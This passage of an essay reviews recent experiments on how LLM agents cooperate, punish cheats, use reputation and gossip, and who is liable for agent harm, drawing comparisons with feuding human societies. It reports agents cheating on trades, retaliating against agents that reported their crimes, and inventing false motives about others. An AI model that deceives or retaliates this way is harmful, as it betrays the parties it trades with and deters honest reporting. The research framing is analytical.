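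AI agents that write their own rules may not choose punishment. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) put six GPT-OSS-120B agents into three games and let them propose and vote on rules every ten turns. In thirty runs, no agent proposed that members pay to punish each other. Some agents proposed a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions, but the rules relied on agents to comply voluntarily.

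An automated search that tested many sets of rules before the game began did produce rules that included punishment. In the game with a shared pool, they required agents to contribute all ten of their tokens and to spend one punishing anyone who gave less. They scored 0.472 on a measure that combined productivity, survival and harm, against 0.376 for the rules agents wrote themselves. The researchers then changed the game so that the pool lost a quarter of whatever agents put in. The imposed rules still made agents contribute, and they now scored 0.477, below the 0.536 for the agents' own rules. The game also had a central power, an overseer that removed the poorest agent every ten rounds.

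### Refusing to deal with cheats

Refusing to trade with a cheat takes fewer resources than fining one. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents that each made one good and needed two others. An agent could accept a trade, refuse it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, they added 16 agents programmed always to cheat and measured the average benefit that the original agents accumulated.

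| What agents could do | Total benefit per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Cut links to cheats and seek new partners, with public reputation scores | 1,352 |
| Talk and trade only | 1,209 |
| Talk and trade, with public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for fines to agents leaving the cost of punishing to others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, the market with fines should have done about as well as the one without. It was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. The agents may have wasted resources on punishing each other, as the Gemini agents did, or the risk of being fined may have discouraged trade. Each version was run only once, so chance could also account for some of the difference.

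Refusing to deal with a cheat requires knowing who has cheated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games where each player gains by letting the others down. On a scale from 0 (everyone lets the others down) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the agents scored 0.07 when they met only once and 0.59 when they kept meeting the same partner. When partners changed but agents could see each new partner's record, they scored only 0.32.

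A record of past acts can mislead because it doesn't show whether an agent refused to help a cheat or an honest partner. A feuding society faces the same problem in telling a revenge killing from a first offence. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also showed agents how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. Despite this extra information, the score fell to 0.23, possibly because the models handled long histories badly.

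Agents did better when they could tell each other what they thought of an act. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a giving game in which no pair met twice. After each round, the recipient sent everyone a message about the giver in one of five tones of varying severity. The researchers proved that self-interested agents can keep giving under such a system if they value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one, where c is what the giver loses by a gift and b is what the recipient gains. If the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, agents must value the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. But a society in which nobody gives is also stable, so the proof does not show that cooperation will start.

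When agents could gossip, they cooperated more and gradually stopped giving to persistent cheats. Two of the models never gave anything without gossip. Simple labels of good or bad could not fully replace the gossip messages. This fits an argument by Hadfield, who also worked on this paper, that people can punish together only if they agree on what counts as a wrong.

In an earlier system, described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents decided after each encounter whether to gossip and whom to tell. Ng and Shen report that cooperation in one game rose from 19 to 85 per cent when the agents could also cut links to cheats.

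Reporting an offender can be dangerous, though. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), agents that had committed crimes retaliated against the agents that reported them. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a feud. Penalties backed by conclusive proof reduced crime among most agents but did not change the behaviour of the main offender, which the researchers had prompted to offend.

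### Who the agent is and who pays

A Montenegrin family knew whose kin had killed its son, but someone cheated by an AI agent may not know who runs it, and the agent itself is not a legal entity. Alan Chan and colleagues propose several remedies in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). Identity binding would link an agent or its actions to a verified person or company, without necessarily making the name public. Certification would give others some assurance about how the agent behaves, and an agent ID would hold information about a particular running copy of the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the proposals also include ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

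Knowing who runs an agent does not settle who must pay for harm it causes. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies risks but does not assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* asks whether an operator under sanction should be allowed to create "new" agents. If so, the operator could escape a bad reputation by starting again under another name. Possible safeguards include non-transferable identities and a permanent record of who created each agent, including agents created by other agents.

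*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes instead that agents have identities independent of any human operator, and their own digital wallets and reputations. An agent would then have property to lose, but its victims might no longer have a person or company to pursue. It is also hard to know which losses would deter an agent because, as Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), even if agents optimise for something, we cannot be sure what it is.

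### The conditions that feud relied on

None of these experiments tests whether AI agents could keep order as feuding families did, so any comparison is an inference. Agents seem to lack several of the conditions that made the threat of feud believable.

A man could flee a feud, but his relatives were still there to answer for him. An AI agent's operator can delete it and start another. If identity binding reliably linked agents to their operators, the operator would be the nearest equivalent to a vengeance group. Collective liability might make more sense for operators than it did for the Bedouin, because an operator can usually change or switch off an agent, whereas most members of a Bedouin section had little control over a violent cousin. An operator also has money and a reputation to lose, whatever the agent is optimising for.

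Offences may be easier to make public among agents than in the mountains of Albania, since software can record every transaction, but motives are harder to record. In another of Ng and Shen's tests, hostile agents cited real trades and invented bad motives for them. These false claims, together with bait offers that wasted honest agents' time, reduced honest agents' total benefit by 13.3 per cent, even though a neutral program was available to carry out trades safely. A feud could start from a similar mistake about why someone had acted.

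The experiments provide little evidence about ties across groups. In one of the Avalon-M1 tests, agents could allocate tokens to themselves, their own team or a pool that benefited all eight agents, and the common pool never received more than 1 per cent. The agents had no equivalent of a wife's brother on the other side who might have pressed them to settle.

Most of the experiments also gave agents equal resources at the start. Outside the laboratory, one company might run thousands of agents and another only a few. Threats of retaliation would then protect the company with more agents much better, just as they protected large families in Iceland better than small ones. If customers preferred the company that won its disputes, its advantage could grow as a successful chieftain's did.
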